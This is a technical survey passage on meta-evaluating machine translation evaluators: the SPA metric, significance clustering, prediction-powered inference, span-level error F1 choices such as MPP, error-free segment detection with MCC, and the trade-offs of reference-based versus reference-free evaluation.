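Thompson and colleagues compared how stable SPA and pairwise accuracy are, and how well they separate evaluators, on six WMT data sets from 2022 and 2023 with 12 to 15 systems each. When they left out some systems, the ranking of evaluators changed less under SPA than under pairwise accuracy in all six data sets. When they reduced the number of segments, the confidence intervals of the two evaluators they examined were narrower under SPA. SPA also yielded 31% more significant differences between evaluators on average.

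Lavie and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 2025 data, partly to find out whether SPA was responsible for the surprisingly good results of chrF and similar evaluators. It wasn't, since SPA and pairwise accuracy differed by no more than 0.02 for all but two of the 45 evaluators. GPT-4.1 got 0.849 on both. But SPA divided the evaluators into 20 significance clusters, compared with only 10 for pairwise accuracy.

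This makes SPA a more precise version of much the same measurement. WMT still used it in 2026, according to *Hy-MT3*. However, its stability and precision don't prove that it measures the right thing, because a measure can be stable and still be unrelated to the quality of the evaluators.

SPA also has a weakness, because it gives the most credit to an evaluator that is exactly as uncertain as the humans. Suppose system A is slightly better than B, but the human scores are too noisy to show it clearly and give a p-value of 0.30. A less noisy evaluator that correctly detects the difference with a p-value of 0.01 would get a credit of 0.71, while one as uncertain as the humans would get 1. The humans' uncertainty depends partly on how similar the systems are and partly on how many segments the organizers could afford to annotate. With enough segments, the p-values for any real difference approach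 0 or 1, and SPA approaches pairwise accuracy.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* makes the related criticism that SPA is a heuristic, because a p-value measures neither how much better a system is nor the probability that it is better. SPA scores also need a baseline for comparison. In 2025, an evaluator that saw only the source had an SPA of 0.509, so an SPA of 0.6 is a much weaker result than it seems.

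### Testing whether one evaluator beats another

If one evaluator has an SPA of 0.81 and another 0.79, the difference may be due to chance variation in the test set. WMT checks this with another permutation test, which swaps the scores of two evaluators instead of two systems. The program puts both evaluators' scores on a common scale, swaps them on randomly chosen outputs, and recalculates how well each set agrees with the human judgments. It repeats this for up to 1,000 rounds and counts how often the random swaps produce a difference as large as the real one. The difference is significant if this happens in less than 5% of the rounds. To save time, the program calculates the p-value after every 100 rounds and stops early if it is below 0.02 or above 0.50.

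This test takes a lot of computation with tie-calibrated accuracy, because each round would need a new search for the best tie threshold for both evaluators. Freitag and colleagues avoided the repeated searches in 2024 by choosing the thresholds once, marking whether each evaluator judged each pair of translations correctly, and then swapping those marks. They found this to be a reasonable approximation.

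The organizers turn the test results into ranks by moving down the list from the best evaluator. Each evaluator gets rank 1 until one differs significantly from any of those above it. That evaluator starts rank 2, and the process continues from there.

Both WMT reports warn that this way of assigning ranks can separate two evaluators that are statistically indistinguishable. Suppose X, Y and Z have SPAs of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, and only the difference between X and Z is significant. Then X and Y get rank 1 and Z gets rank 2, although the difference between Y and Z is not significant. Readers who care about a particular pair should check the test result for that pair. Testing many pairs can also produce false positives. With 45 evaluators there are 990 pairs, so even if all the evaluators were equally good, about 50 differences would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

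### How many systems and segments?

There is no fixed minimum number of systems or segments, because the two help in different ways. Adding systems gives more pairs on which to test the evaluator. With 5 systems there are 10 pairs, and one reversed pair changes pairwise accuracy by 0.1. With 15 systems there are 105 pairs, and one reversed pair changes it by less than 0.01. The pairs are not independent, however, because a mistake about one system usually affects several of them.

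Even 15 systems are not enough to separate all evaluators. Thompson and colleagues compared 20 evaluators, or 190 pairs, on the 2022 English–Russian data. The difference between evaluators was significant for 133 pairs with SPA and for 88 with pairwise accuracy.

More segments make it clearer which system in each pair is better. If the difference between two systems' scores on a segment has a standard deviation of σ, and the true average difference is d, then a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about

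n = (2.49 × σ / d)²

segments to detect the difference 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of 6 penalty points, which is only an assumption for illustration, a true difference of 1 point takes about 220 segments and a difference of 0.2 points about 5,600.

The 2024 English–German gold scores covered 486 segments, and the five best systems had mean penalties between 1.58 and 1.81. An evaluator that orders these five differently from the humans may not be wrong. Adding segments would help settle their order, but adding weak systems would only make the overall agreement look better.

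### How large a difference in score matters

Developers often ask the reverse question of whether people will notice if a new system gains one BLEU point. Lavie and colleagues estimated this from the 14 language pairs with references in the 2025 data. For every pair of systems, they tested whether the human scores differed significantly. They then fitted a curve that predicts how likely a significant difference in human scores is, given the difference in an evaluator's scores. They constrained the curve so that it never falls as the difference in the evaluator's scores grows.

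They did the same for significance according to the evaluator's own scores. The table shows how large a difference has to be for 80% confidence:

| Evaluator | Significant by the evaluator's own scores | Significant by human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

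A gain of one BLEU point is usually statistically significant, but human judges are likely to confirm an improvement only when the gain reaches about three points. For all six evaluators, the gain needed for likely human confirmation is roughly three to four and a half times the gain needed for statistical significance. A significance test on BLEU scores shows only that the gain would probably recur on similar texts, not that BLEU measures quality.

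These thresholds are rough guides, and Lavie and colleagues warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation. The thresholds pool results from very different languages. A threshold for human significance also depends on how many segments people judged, because more annotation would have made smaller differences significant. The 2025 systems also varied widely in quality, so the thresholds may not suit a developer who compares two versions of the same system.

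### Using the evaluator together with human judgments

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* combines the evaluator's scores with those of human judges instead of replacing the judges. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

Suppose people have judged two systems on L segments, and the evaluator has scored those segments and U others. Let D be the difference between the two systems' human scores on a segment, and F the difference between their evaluator scores. The estimated quality difference is

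estimate = D̄ + λ(F̄ᵤ − F̄ₗ)

Here D̄ is the average human difference on the judged segments, F̄ₗ is the evaluator's average difference on the same segments, and F̄ᵤ is its average difference on the other segments. λ sets how much the evaluator influences the estimate. With λ = 0, the estimate is the ordinary human result.

The term in brackets corrects for a choice of segments that happens to be unrepresentative. In the running example, the experts put A ahead of B by 1.25 points on average, and the evaluator puts A ahead by 0.375. Suppose the evaluator also scores 1,000 other segments and puts A ahead by 0.9 on those. The four segments the experts judged were apparently less favorable to A than usual, so the human result probably understates A's lead. With λ = 0.83, the estimate rises to 1.25 + 0.83 × (0.9 − 0.375), or 1.69.

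This works even if the evaluator is biased. If it always gives A three points too many, both F̄ᵤ and F̄ₗ rise by three and the bias cancels out. For any fixed λ, the correction is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased. The choice of λ only affects its precision, and the best value is

λ = Cov(D, F) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(F)]

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. In practice, researchers estimate both from the judged segments. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

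(Var(D) / L) × [1 − r² × U / (L + U)]

where r is the Pearson correlation between D and F. The first factor is the variance of the human-only result. If U is much larger than L, the second factor is close to 1 − r². The combined method then needs only 1 − r² times as many judged segments for the same precision, so it saves a share of r². Averaging r² over all pairs of systems gives the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, the measure introduced earlier for segments.

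The sign of r doesn't affect the saving, because λ becomes negative when the covariance does. The paper therefore says that its ratio is not a measure of agreement.

Most current evaluators reduce the amount of annotation needed only modestly. A correlation of 0.25, the top of the range of averages reported for the six WMT data sets, reduces it by only about 6%.

### Does the combined method work?

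The researchers tested it on those data sets, in which people had judged every output. They treated the average difference in human scores over a full data set as the truth, then repeatedly drew samples and hid most of the human scores, leaving 20 to 200 segments with human scores and 800 with only evaluator scores.

The danger of relying on an evaluator alone was most obvious with GEMBA. Its 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems were very narrow but contained the true value only about 30% of the time. Adding segments doesn't fix this, because it narrows the interval around a biased estimate. The combined method's intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the human scores alone. BLEU narrowed the intervals too, though much less than MetricX.

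Both systems should translate the same segments. Judging them on different segments increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the data set. With few judged segments, the usual test based on the normal distribution can produce too many false positives, so the researchers recommend a permutation test instead.

They also compared how well several measures separate evaluators from each other. The table shows how many pairs of evaluators differed significantly under each measure:

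| Data set | All pairs | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | SPA | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 465 | 355 | 284 | 196 | 306 | 412 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 435 | 354 | 289 | 270 | 314 | 373 |
| 2022 Chinese–English | 465 | 402 | 348 | 315 | 358 | 422 |
| 2023 English–Chinese | 561 | 493 | 423 | 409 | 440 | 507 |
| 2023 Japanese–English | 595 | 389 | 266 | 272 | 338 | 500 |
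| 2024 Czech–Ukrainian | 300 | 234 | 208 | 197 | 225 | 247 |

The saving ratio ranks first everywhere, probably because it uses hundreds of segment differences per pair of systems instead of one average per system. It also gave the most stable rankings when the researchers used fewer segments. But Pearson's r beats SPA in every row, even though WMT had dropped r for good reasons, so finding many significant differences is useful only if the measure suits the purpose.

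The saving ratio isn't suitable for choosing a replacement for human judges, because it ignores any average bias toward a system. Its rankings of evaluators resemble those of segment-level measures, especially pairwise difference correlation, more than those of SPA. The researchers themselves say it can't replace the other measures.

The paper lists further limits. The method doesn't treat disagreement between annotators as a separate source of error. It estimates λ and the width of the confidence interval from the same judged segments, which can make the interval too narrow. It also assumes that a system's score is the average of its segment scores, so it may not apply to BLEU or chrF computed over the whole set. The experiments cover only machine translation.

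The combined estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the annotated segments are a random sample of all the segments. In 2025, WMT instead annotated the sources on which the systems' translations differed most. On such a selection, both the human and the evaluator differences may be unusually large, and the correction would no longer be zero on average. The combined method therefore requires choosing segments at random, even if a more selective choice would separate the systems faster.

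## Checking which errors the evaluator marks

Some evaluators return marked errors as well as a score, and a good score can come from the wrong marks. Suppose two evaluators each mark one major error in "I don't speak Spanish!", the faulty translation of "We don't speak Italian":

| Evaluator | Marked as a major error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Spanish" | 5 |
| Second | "speak" | 5 |

If the expert marked only "Spanish", both evaluators match the expert's penalty exactly, so any correlation or accuracy computed from their scores is the same for both. But the second evaluator marked a correct word and missed the real error, so anyone who used its marks to correct the translation would change the wrong word. Researchers therefore also compare the spans an evaluator marks with the spans experts mark.

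### Precision and recall over characters

In 2025, WMT compared spans character by character. Precision is the share of the evaluator's marked characters that the expert also marked. Recall is the share of the expert's marked characters that the evaluator also marked. F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expert's mark covers 10 characters, and the evaluator's mark covers 20, including those 10. Precision is 10/20 = 0.5, recall is 10/10 = 1, and F1 is 0.67.

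Lavie and colleagues also took severity into account. A shared character earns full credit if both marks have the same severity, and half credit if one is major and the other minor. If the evaluator in the example also got the severity wrong, the 10 shared characters earn 5 points. Precision falls to 5/20 = 0.25, recall to 5/10 = 0.5, and F1 to 0.33. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) uses the same half-credit rule for translated speech.

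Counting characters gives long errors more weight. If a translation contains a 90-character garbled clause and a 10-character wrong date, an evaluator that finds only the clause has a recall of 0.9, even though it missed one of the two errors, which may well be the more serious one.

### Segments without errors

Experts often find no errors in a segment. If the evaluator finds none either, precision and recall are both 0/0, so their values have to be set by convention. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) sets precision to 1 when the evaluator marks nothing and recall to 1 when the experts mark nothing. F1 is then 1 if neither marks an error and 0 if only one does.

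How much this matters depends on how F1 is averaged. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each segment and takes the mean, while micro-averaging pools the marks from all segments and computes F1 once. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, 77.4% of the translations had no marked errors. An evaluator that marked nothing would get a macro F1 of 0.774 and a micro F1 of 0 on this data.

Leaving out the error-free segments would not solve the problem, because false alarms in perfect translations would then cost nothing.

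### How the choice of measure reorders evaluators

Perrella and colleagues compared WMT25's character counting with three measures that pair up whole errors:

- **Exact match** accepts a pair only if both marks start and end at the same character.
- **Partial overlap** gives full credit for a pair that shares at least one character.
- **Partial overlap with partial credit (MPP)** accepts the same pairs, but each pair adds only its own character precision and recall. The measure then averages over errors, so a short error counts as much as a long one.

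Each mark can belong to only one pair, and the program chooses the pairing with the highest F1. None of the four versions compared takes severity into account.

In one of their examples, the experts marked "The", "quick" and "fox" as three separate errors in "The quick brown fox jumps", and the evaluator marked "The quick" and "fox". The four measures give very different results:

| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
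|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| Partial overlap | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| MPP | 7/9 | 2/3 | 0.72 |
| WMT25 characters | 11/12 | 11/11 | 0.96 |

WMT25's measure does not reflect that the evaluator found two errors where the experts found three. It would even give a perfect F1 to an evaluator that reported a separate error for each of the 11 characters the experts marked, although 11 errors would make the penalty far too high.

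The choice also changes the ranking of real evaluators. These are some of the ranks, out of 13, on the two WMT25 language pairs with MQM annotation:

| Evaluator | Exact, micro | Partial overlap, micro | WMT25, micro | MPP, micro | MPP, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| AIP, secondary version | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
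| XCOMET-XL | 12 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| AutoLQA-4.1 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 1 |

AutoLQA-4.1, a fine-tuned GPT model from the company Phrase, moves from last place to first when macro-averaging replaces micro-averaging. Its recall under micro-averaged MPP is only 5.8%, so it probably gained most of its macro score by marking no errors in error-free segments.

Perrella and colleagues tested the measures by deliberately making evaluators worse. They took the marks of four prompted language models on MQM data from 2022 to 2024 and widened every mark on both sides. Scores fell under exact match and MPP, as they should, but rose under partial overlap, because a longer mark is more likely to touch a real error. Exact match was too strict, since even a few extra characters brought scores close to zero and experts themselves disagree about where an error begins.

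They then deleted marks at random. Micro-averaged results fell, as they should, while macro-averaged results rose. Deleting the marks in every segment where the evaluator had found only one error raised the macro average even further.

Perrella and colleagues therefore recommend MPP with micro-averaging. Their tests give strong evidence against partial overlap and macro-averaging, but the case for MPP's one-to-one pairing is weaker. They concede that the best choice depends on the purpose. For example, someone who only wants to highlight suspicious text for an editor may not care whether "The quick" is one error or two.

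The same effect can occur when teams tune their systems for a competition. In *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which covers error detection in translations involving Arabic dialects, widening the marks raised the score by 0.0090 under the competition's scorer but by only 0.0019 under micro-averaged MPP. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) follows the advice on micro-averaging but gives full credit for one shared character. It also checks its results under other matching rules.

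WMT26 (2026) adopted micro-averaged MPP and added severity weights of 1 for a major error and 0.25 for a minor one. A matched pair with different severities gets reduced credit. An evaluator that finds the only major error in a text but misses four minor ones has a recall of 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 0.5, instead of 0.2 with equal weights. The weights also penalize a minor false alarm less than a major one, which the half-credit rule of 2025 did not do. Missing text has no characters to mark, so participants reported omissions in a separate field.

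### Prompting a language model for errors

*The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoMQM, which many current evaluators that mark errors use. Others had already prompted ChatGPT to analyze errors before scoring a translation, but the model still chose the score. With AutoMQM, the model only lists the errors, each with a span, a severity and a category, and a formula adds up the penalties to produce the score.

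The prompt contains the source, the translation, optionally a reference, and a few worked examples. Without examples, the models' answers were often uninformative or hard for a program to read. Results improved as examples were added, up to four, and then levelled off. Fernandes and colleagues tested two versions of Google's PaLM 2. Scores from the larger one, Unicorn, agreed better with human scores when it listed errors than when it gave a score directly. For the smaller one, Bison, the benefit was unclear.

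The marks were also checked, by word rather than by character. Precision covered all errors, but recall covered only the words in major errors, and a word counted as found whatever severity the model gave it. The models found over half of these words. Their precision was low, partly because their marks were too long. Unicorn's marks averaged about five words, compared with about two for the experts' marks. A five-word mark that covers a two-word error has a precision of 0.4.

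A smaller model trained on labelled errors was more precise but missed many more major errors. Which model is better depends on the use, because an editor who reads every marked passage can tolerate false alarms, but a program that rewrites those passages automatically may damage good text.

### Results at WMT25

At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues compared evaluators' marks with those of the first annotator. They scored the second human annotation, which exists for the 14 language pairs with ESA, in the same way. Averaged over these 14 pairs, the results for the baselines and the main submissions were:

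| Evaluator | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotation | 0.400 | 0.675 |
| GemSpanEval | 0.130 | 0.128 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.119 | 0.160 |
| AIP | 0.117 | 0.309 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.113 | 0.151 |
| AutoLQA | 0.086 | 0.159 |

Lavie and colleagues report higher averages for the second annotation, 0.475 and 0.716. Those figures match an average over all 16 pairs that counts the two pairs without a second annotation as perfect agreement. The 14 pairs with a second annotation average 0.400 and 0.675, still far above every evaluator's averages.

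The human average also combines very different scores across language pairs. For English–Maasai, F1 between the two annotations was 0.934, because annotators often marked the whole segment as one error, and two such marks overlap completely. For English–Japanese it was 0.120, barely above AIP's 0.101. The second annotation scored higher than all five evaluators in every language pair, but even people seldom mark the same characters when errors are short and rare.

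GemSpanEval, a Gemma 3 model that Google fine-tuned on earlier MQM marks, had the best micro F1. Its precision was 0.277 and its recall 0.109 over all 16 pairs, so it missed most errors. AIP prompts OpenAI's reasoning models to mark only errors they are sure of, and as few characters as possible, but its micro precision was only 0.098, with a recall of 0.202.

AIP's clear lead in macro F1 is hard to interpret. On average across these 14 pairs, annotators marked no errors in about 62% of the translations. If WMT25 gave full credit for agreeing that a segment has no errors, an evaluator that marked nothing would have scored about 0.62, twice AIP's score.

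The gap between people and machines may be narrower than the table suggests, for two reasons. Perrella and colleagues point out that the same person may have produced both annotations of a translation, which would inflate the human result. Also, a single annotator misses many errors, so some of what counts as the evaluators' false alarms are probably real errors. ESA annotators tend to mark less than MQM annotators. The submitted evaluators' average precision under MPP was 10% on the ESA data and 22% on the MQM data, although the difference in languages may also contribute.

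For a fairer comparison, Perrella and colleagues used MQM data in which three different annotators had marked every translation. One set of marks served as the gold standard, and they scored the other two alongside four prompted models. These are the F1 values under micro-averaged MPP:

| Data set | Two human annotations | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 0.436 and 0.413 | 0.311 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
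| 2022 English–Chinese | 0.275 and 0.300 | 0.299 (Qwen3 235B) |
| 2023 English–German | 0.367 and 0.382 | 0.324 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 0.398 and 0.421 | 0.400 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

People clearly did better than the models on English–German, but the best models roughly matched them on the other two data sets. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may have closed more of the gap.

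Automatic evaluators often match or beat human annotators when judged on scores alone. Perrella and colleagues suggest that checking error locations makes the test more discriminating, because an evaluator that misses one error and invents another can still give the right score.

### When the number of marks is misleading

Even the number of errors xCOMET marks hardly tracks translation quality. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared its marks with human ones on WMT25 data for seven language pairs. The correlation with human ESA scores was −0.14 for the number of xCOMET marks and −0.69 for the number of human marks. The comparison favors the human marks because ESA annotators can see their own marks when they choose a score, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

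xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while one round of human annotation marked 0.72. For Chinese and Japanese, it marked about 40 times as many as people did. It also labelled errors that people considered minor as major or critical.

Kanojia and colleagues needed to choose the best of several machine translations, and they found that it would be a mistake to pick those in which xCOMET marked the fewest errors. One of their selection methods produced the set with the fewest marks, but 131 of its 3,277 documents appeared to be in the wrong language. xCOMET apparently marked few errors in fluent Russian that should have been Kazakh. The team ended up using the marks only to decide between candidates with nearly equal scores, and as hints for a model that corrected translations.

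### Detecting error-free segments

A company that wants to publish translations without review mainly needs to know which ones have no errors. WMT26 (2026) made this a separate task. A segment counts as error-free if the annotator marked no errors and gave it a score of at least 85. Evaluators classify each translation as error-free or not, without using a reference.

The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of error-free segments that the evaluator accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of segments with errors that it accepts, and TN the number it rejects. Then

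MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This is Pearson's r computed on labels of 0 and 1, so guessing gives a value around 0.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 segments are error-free, and an evaluator accepts 150, of which 100 really are error-free. Then TP = 100, FP = 50, FN = 100 and TN = 750, so

MCC = (100 × 750 − 50 × 100) / √(150 × 200 × 800 × 850) = 0.49

The evaluator has an MCC of 0.49. It labels 85% of the segments correctly, but an evaluator that rejected every segment would be right 80% of the time. The MCC of an evaluator that rejects everything is undefined (0/0), and researchers usually set it to 0. WMT26 planned to include such an evaluator as a baseline.

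F1 has a similar weakness when error-free segments are common. If 800 of the 1,000 segments were error-free, an evaluator that accepted all of them would have an F1 of 0.89, but its MCC would again be 0. A high MCC requires an evaluator to recognize both segments with errors and segments without them.

However, MCC doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. Publishing a bad translation is usually worse than sending a good one to an editor, but FP and FN have the same role in the formula. In the example, a third of the accepted translations contain errors, which many publishers would find unacceptable. Precision reflects this error rate directly, and WMT26 planned to report it along with recall.

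Evaluators that mark errors can enter the task without extra work. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one that accepts a segment if no errors remain after it merges three passes by GPT-4.1 mini. WMT26 converted marks into labels the same way by default. This rule penalizes evaluators that mark too much, because a single falsely marked error rejects a perfect translation. It also can't reproduce cases where the annotator marked nothing but gave a score of 80.

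Evaluators that return a score need a threshold instead. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, found that two evaluators separated the two kinds of segment about equally well across all thresholds but differed in how much their MCC depended on the exact threshold. One had a slightly higher peak MCC, while the other stayed near its peak over a wider range of thresholds. They preferred the one with the wider range because WMT26 used a new annotation protocol, so the best threshold on older data might not be the best on the new data.

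Both papers predate the official results, and the WMT26 figures that *Hy-MT3* reprints are for score prediction, not for this task.

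## What changes when the evaluator sees a reference

A reference-based evaluator measures how close an output is to one accepted answer, while a reference-free evaluator must judge from the source alone whether the output is right, which takes much of the skill the task itself requires. Both kinds of evaluator can misjudge the same sentence.

The German sentence *Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater* is about a man with a bad hangover, but *Kater* also means "cat". Here are a reference, a correct paraphrase (invented for this comparison) and a real mistranslation, with punctuation marks counted as words:

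| Text | Words that also occur in the reference |
|---|---|
| Reference: "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover." | – |
| Paraphrase: "But he isn't sick, just badly hungover." | 4 of 9 |
| Mistranslation: "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat." | 9 of 13 |

An evaluator that counts shared words gives the translation with "cat" a higher score. A better reference-based evaluator would detect the mistranslation even if it couldn't process German, because the reference mentions a hangover and no cat. But it might still lower the paraphrase's score for being worded differently.

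Prism-src, a reference-free evaluator, scores a translation by the average log-probability that a translation model assigns to its words, given the source. It can't detect the mistranslation because its own model would make the same mistake, so it scores the mistranslation higher (−0.4) than the reference (−1.6). If these are natural logarithms, the typical word probability is 0.67 for the mistranslation and 0.20 for the reference.

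### Using an evaluator to write translations

The example comes from Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, who argue that researchers shouldn't use reference-free evaluators to measure progress in translation or summarization. Their argument goes like this:

1. A translation model assigns scores to possible outputs for a source, and a search procedure looks for the output with the highest score.
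2. A reference-free evaluator also takes a source x and an output y and returns a score M(x, y).
3. One can therefore use the evaluator as a translation model, by searching for the y that maximizes M(x, y).
4. This best-scoring output works like a hidden reference. Outputs that resemble it get high scores, and outputs that differ from it get low ones, even if they differ because they are better.
5. Ranking systems with the evaluator therefore rewards them for becoming more like the evaluator's own model.

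A reference-based evaluator also needs the reference, which a system doesn't have when it translates, so nobody can run this search on it directly.

Deutsch and colleagues tried the search on three evaluators. For Prism-src, they ran the underlying translation model. For COMET-QE, a regression model, they took a list of candidates from a strong translation system and kept the highest-scoring one. QuestEval evaluates a summary by generating questions from both the source and the summary, then checking whether each text answers the questions generated from the other. They built summaries for it by repeatedly adding the source sentence that raised the score most.

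Outputs optimized for a reference-free evaluator got its highest score in every comparison with the systems in the WMT 2019 data and in two summarization data sets. For German–English, the best submitted system had a COMET-QE score of 0.347, and picking from a list of candidate translations raised this to 0.478. Reference-based evaluators often rated the same outputs as average or worse. On one of the summarization data sets, the summaries tuned to QuestEval were among the worst according to ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with the reference.

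Prism-src and QuestEval gave human references low scores. In the German–English data, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the references. COMET-QE was less biased against human text, probably because its training data included human ratings of human translations.

To test whether there really is a hidden reference, the researchers used each evaluator's best-scoring outputs as references for other evaluators. They then correlated the resulting system scores with those of the original evaluator:

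| Reference-free evaluator | Similarity to its best outputs measured with | Average Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore | 0.95 |
| Prism-src | BLEURT | 0.86 |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 |
| COMET-QE | BLEURT | 0.83 |
| QuestEval | QAEval | 0.88 |
| QuestEval | BERTScore | 0.74 |

These high correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because good systems' outputs resemble almost any decent translation more than bad systems' outputs do. An unbiased evaluator would therefore also produce a high correlation, as long as its best-scoring outputs were reasonably good. A control would help, such as repeating the calculation with outputs from an unrelated translation model.

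Deutsch and colleagues also discuss a 2021 experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, who found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high because their output resembled its own. They reply that their correlations show a bias, even if that experiment found no harm to the rankings. Their evidence about quality is also limited, because they had no human ratings of the outputs they generated. They used reference-based evaluators instead, which is awkward in a paper about whether references are necessary.

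### How far the argument goes

Any judge who sees only the source and the output, including an MQM annotator, would score some output highest. If the judge were perfect, that output would be a perfect translation, and it would be fine for systems to become more like it. So being able to turn an evaluator into a generator doesn't by itself show that the evaluator is biased. The harm comes from the evaluator's mistakes, and the experiments show that evaluators from around 2020 made many.

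Much of the argument also applies to reference-based evaluators. They usually score the reference itself highest, so they penalize an output that improves on it. Developers can also approximately optimize a system's output for these evaluators with minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system generates many candidates, scores each one against the others as if they were references, and returns the candidate with the highest average score.

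The remaining difference is that an evaluator with a human reference pulls systems toward a human translation, while an evaluator without one pulls them toward whatever its own model would write. In 2022 this was a strong reason to prefer references, because the human translations were very likely better. If the evaluator's model now translates better than the person who wrote the reference, the same reasoning favors leaving the reference out.

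A stronger judge should therefore partly weaken the argument. If the judge can translate better than every system it scores, no system loses points for being better than the judge. But the judge can still favor systems that make the same kinds of mistakes as it does, and a search through many candidates can still find outputs it wrongly scores highly. For example, xCOMET marked few errors in fluent Russian output that should have been Kazakh. The newest systems pose a further problem, because there may be no existing judge that translates much better than they do.

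Deutsch and colleagues recommend reference-free evaluators for diagnosis, such as flagging translations that need editing. They accept that evaluating some qualities, like fluency or a summary's faithfulness to its source, doesn't require a reference.

### The case against references

A sentence usually has many good translations, and a reference is only one of them. In the *Kater* example, a translator could choose "ill" or "sick", keep the two clauses or merge them, and use a more or less colloquial phrase for the hangover. None of these choices is an error, but each can move the output further from the reference. More references would help, but translators cost money, so test sets usually have only one.

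Some tasks have no agreed standard for a good answer, as *REFEREE* (Huang and Kochmar, 2024) points out for text simplification. One writer might replace difficult words, another might split long sentences, and a third might cut details. A reference that splits sentences is little help in judging an output that replaces words.

In question answering, the reference may leave out correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges that rely only on references give these answers low scores. Averaging several judges doesn't fix this, because they all use the same incomplete reference.

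References can also be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a popular chatbot benchmark. They found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. This is stronger evidence about unchecked machine-written references than about human-written ones, but people make mistakes too.

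The most serious objection to using a reference is that systems may now be better than the reference. Human translations clearly led the 2020 English–German data, but in the 2026 test of contrastive ESA the human English–Japanese translation ranked only third to fifth out of ten. An evaluator that measures distance from such a translation penalizes the best systems for the differences that make them better.

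WMT used machine translations corrected by people for some of its 2026 references. These may avoid some human mistakes, but they probably resemble the output of the system that produced the draft and so bring back the bias that Deutsch and colleagues found in reference-free evaluators.

Qin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) report in *T5SCORE* that their evaluator judged top systems more accurately from the source than from a reference. This fits the objection, although the reference-based version did better on their 2021 MQM data as a whole.

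A reference is still useful, as long as the evaluator doesn't treat every difference from it as an error. A reader who doesn't know that *Kater* can mean a hangover learns it even from a clumsy reference.

### What the annotators compared

Gold scores depend on the same choice. MQM and ESA annotators compare the output with the source, so they don't penalize a translation for differing from the reference. Other data sets contain human judgments made with a reference in view:

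| Human judgments | What the annotators compared the output with |
|---|---|
| MQM and ESA at WMT | the source |
| WMT's older crowd ratings of translations into English | a reference translation |
| ReXVal and RadEvalX (radiology) | the original radiologist's report |
| VERDICTS (answers to questions) | the question and an expert's answer |

An evaluator has an advantage if it sees what the annotators saw. If the annotators relied on a wrong reference, a reference-based evaluator can agree with them by repeating the mistake, while a reference-free evaluator that judges correctly scores lower for disagreeing. MQM annotators don't see a reference, so a wrong one misleads only the evaluator that uses it.

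The clearest example comes from radiology, where researchers compare a system's report on a chest X-ray with the report that a radiologist wrote for the same patient. *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) describes the data that many researchers use to validate evaluators for this task. The dataset covers 50 X-ray studies with four candidate reports each, making 200 pairs of a candidate and an original report.

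Six radiologists saw the original report at the top of the page and the four candidates below it in random order. For each candidate they counted the clinically significant and insignificant errors in six categories:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier study that the original report doesn't make
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier study

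If the original radiologist overlooked a small nodule and the candidate mentions it, the mention counts as a false finding under this definition. An evaluator that saw the nodule on the X-ray would therefore disagree with the gold count.

The candidates are also unusual because they are existing reports, not ones a system wrote for these patients. Yu and colleagues searched a large collection for the reports most similar to the original according to BLEU, BERTScore, and two radiology measures based on the programs CheXbert and RadGraph. This gave the radiologists reasonably accurate reports with distinct errors to count. But every candidate resembles the original by at least one measure, so the data contain few tests of the hardest case for a reference-based evaluator, which is a correct report written very differently from the original.

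*Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* follows a similar design, with two radiologists, eight error categories and 100 studies from another collection.

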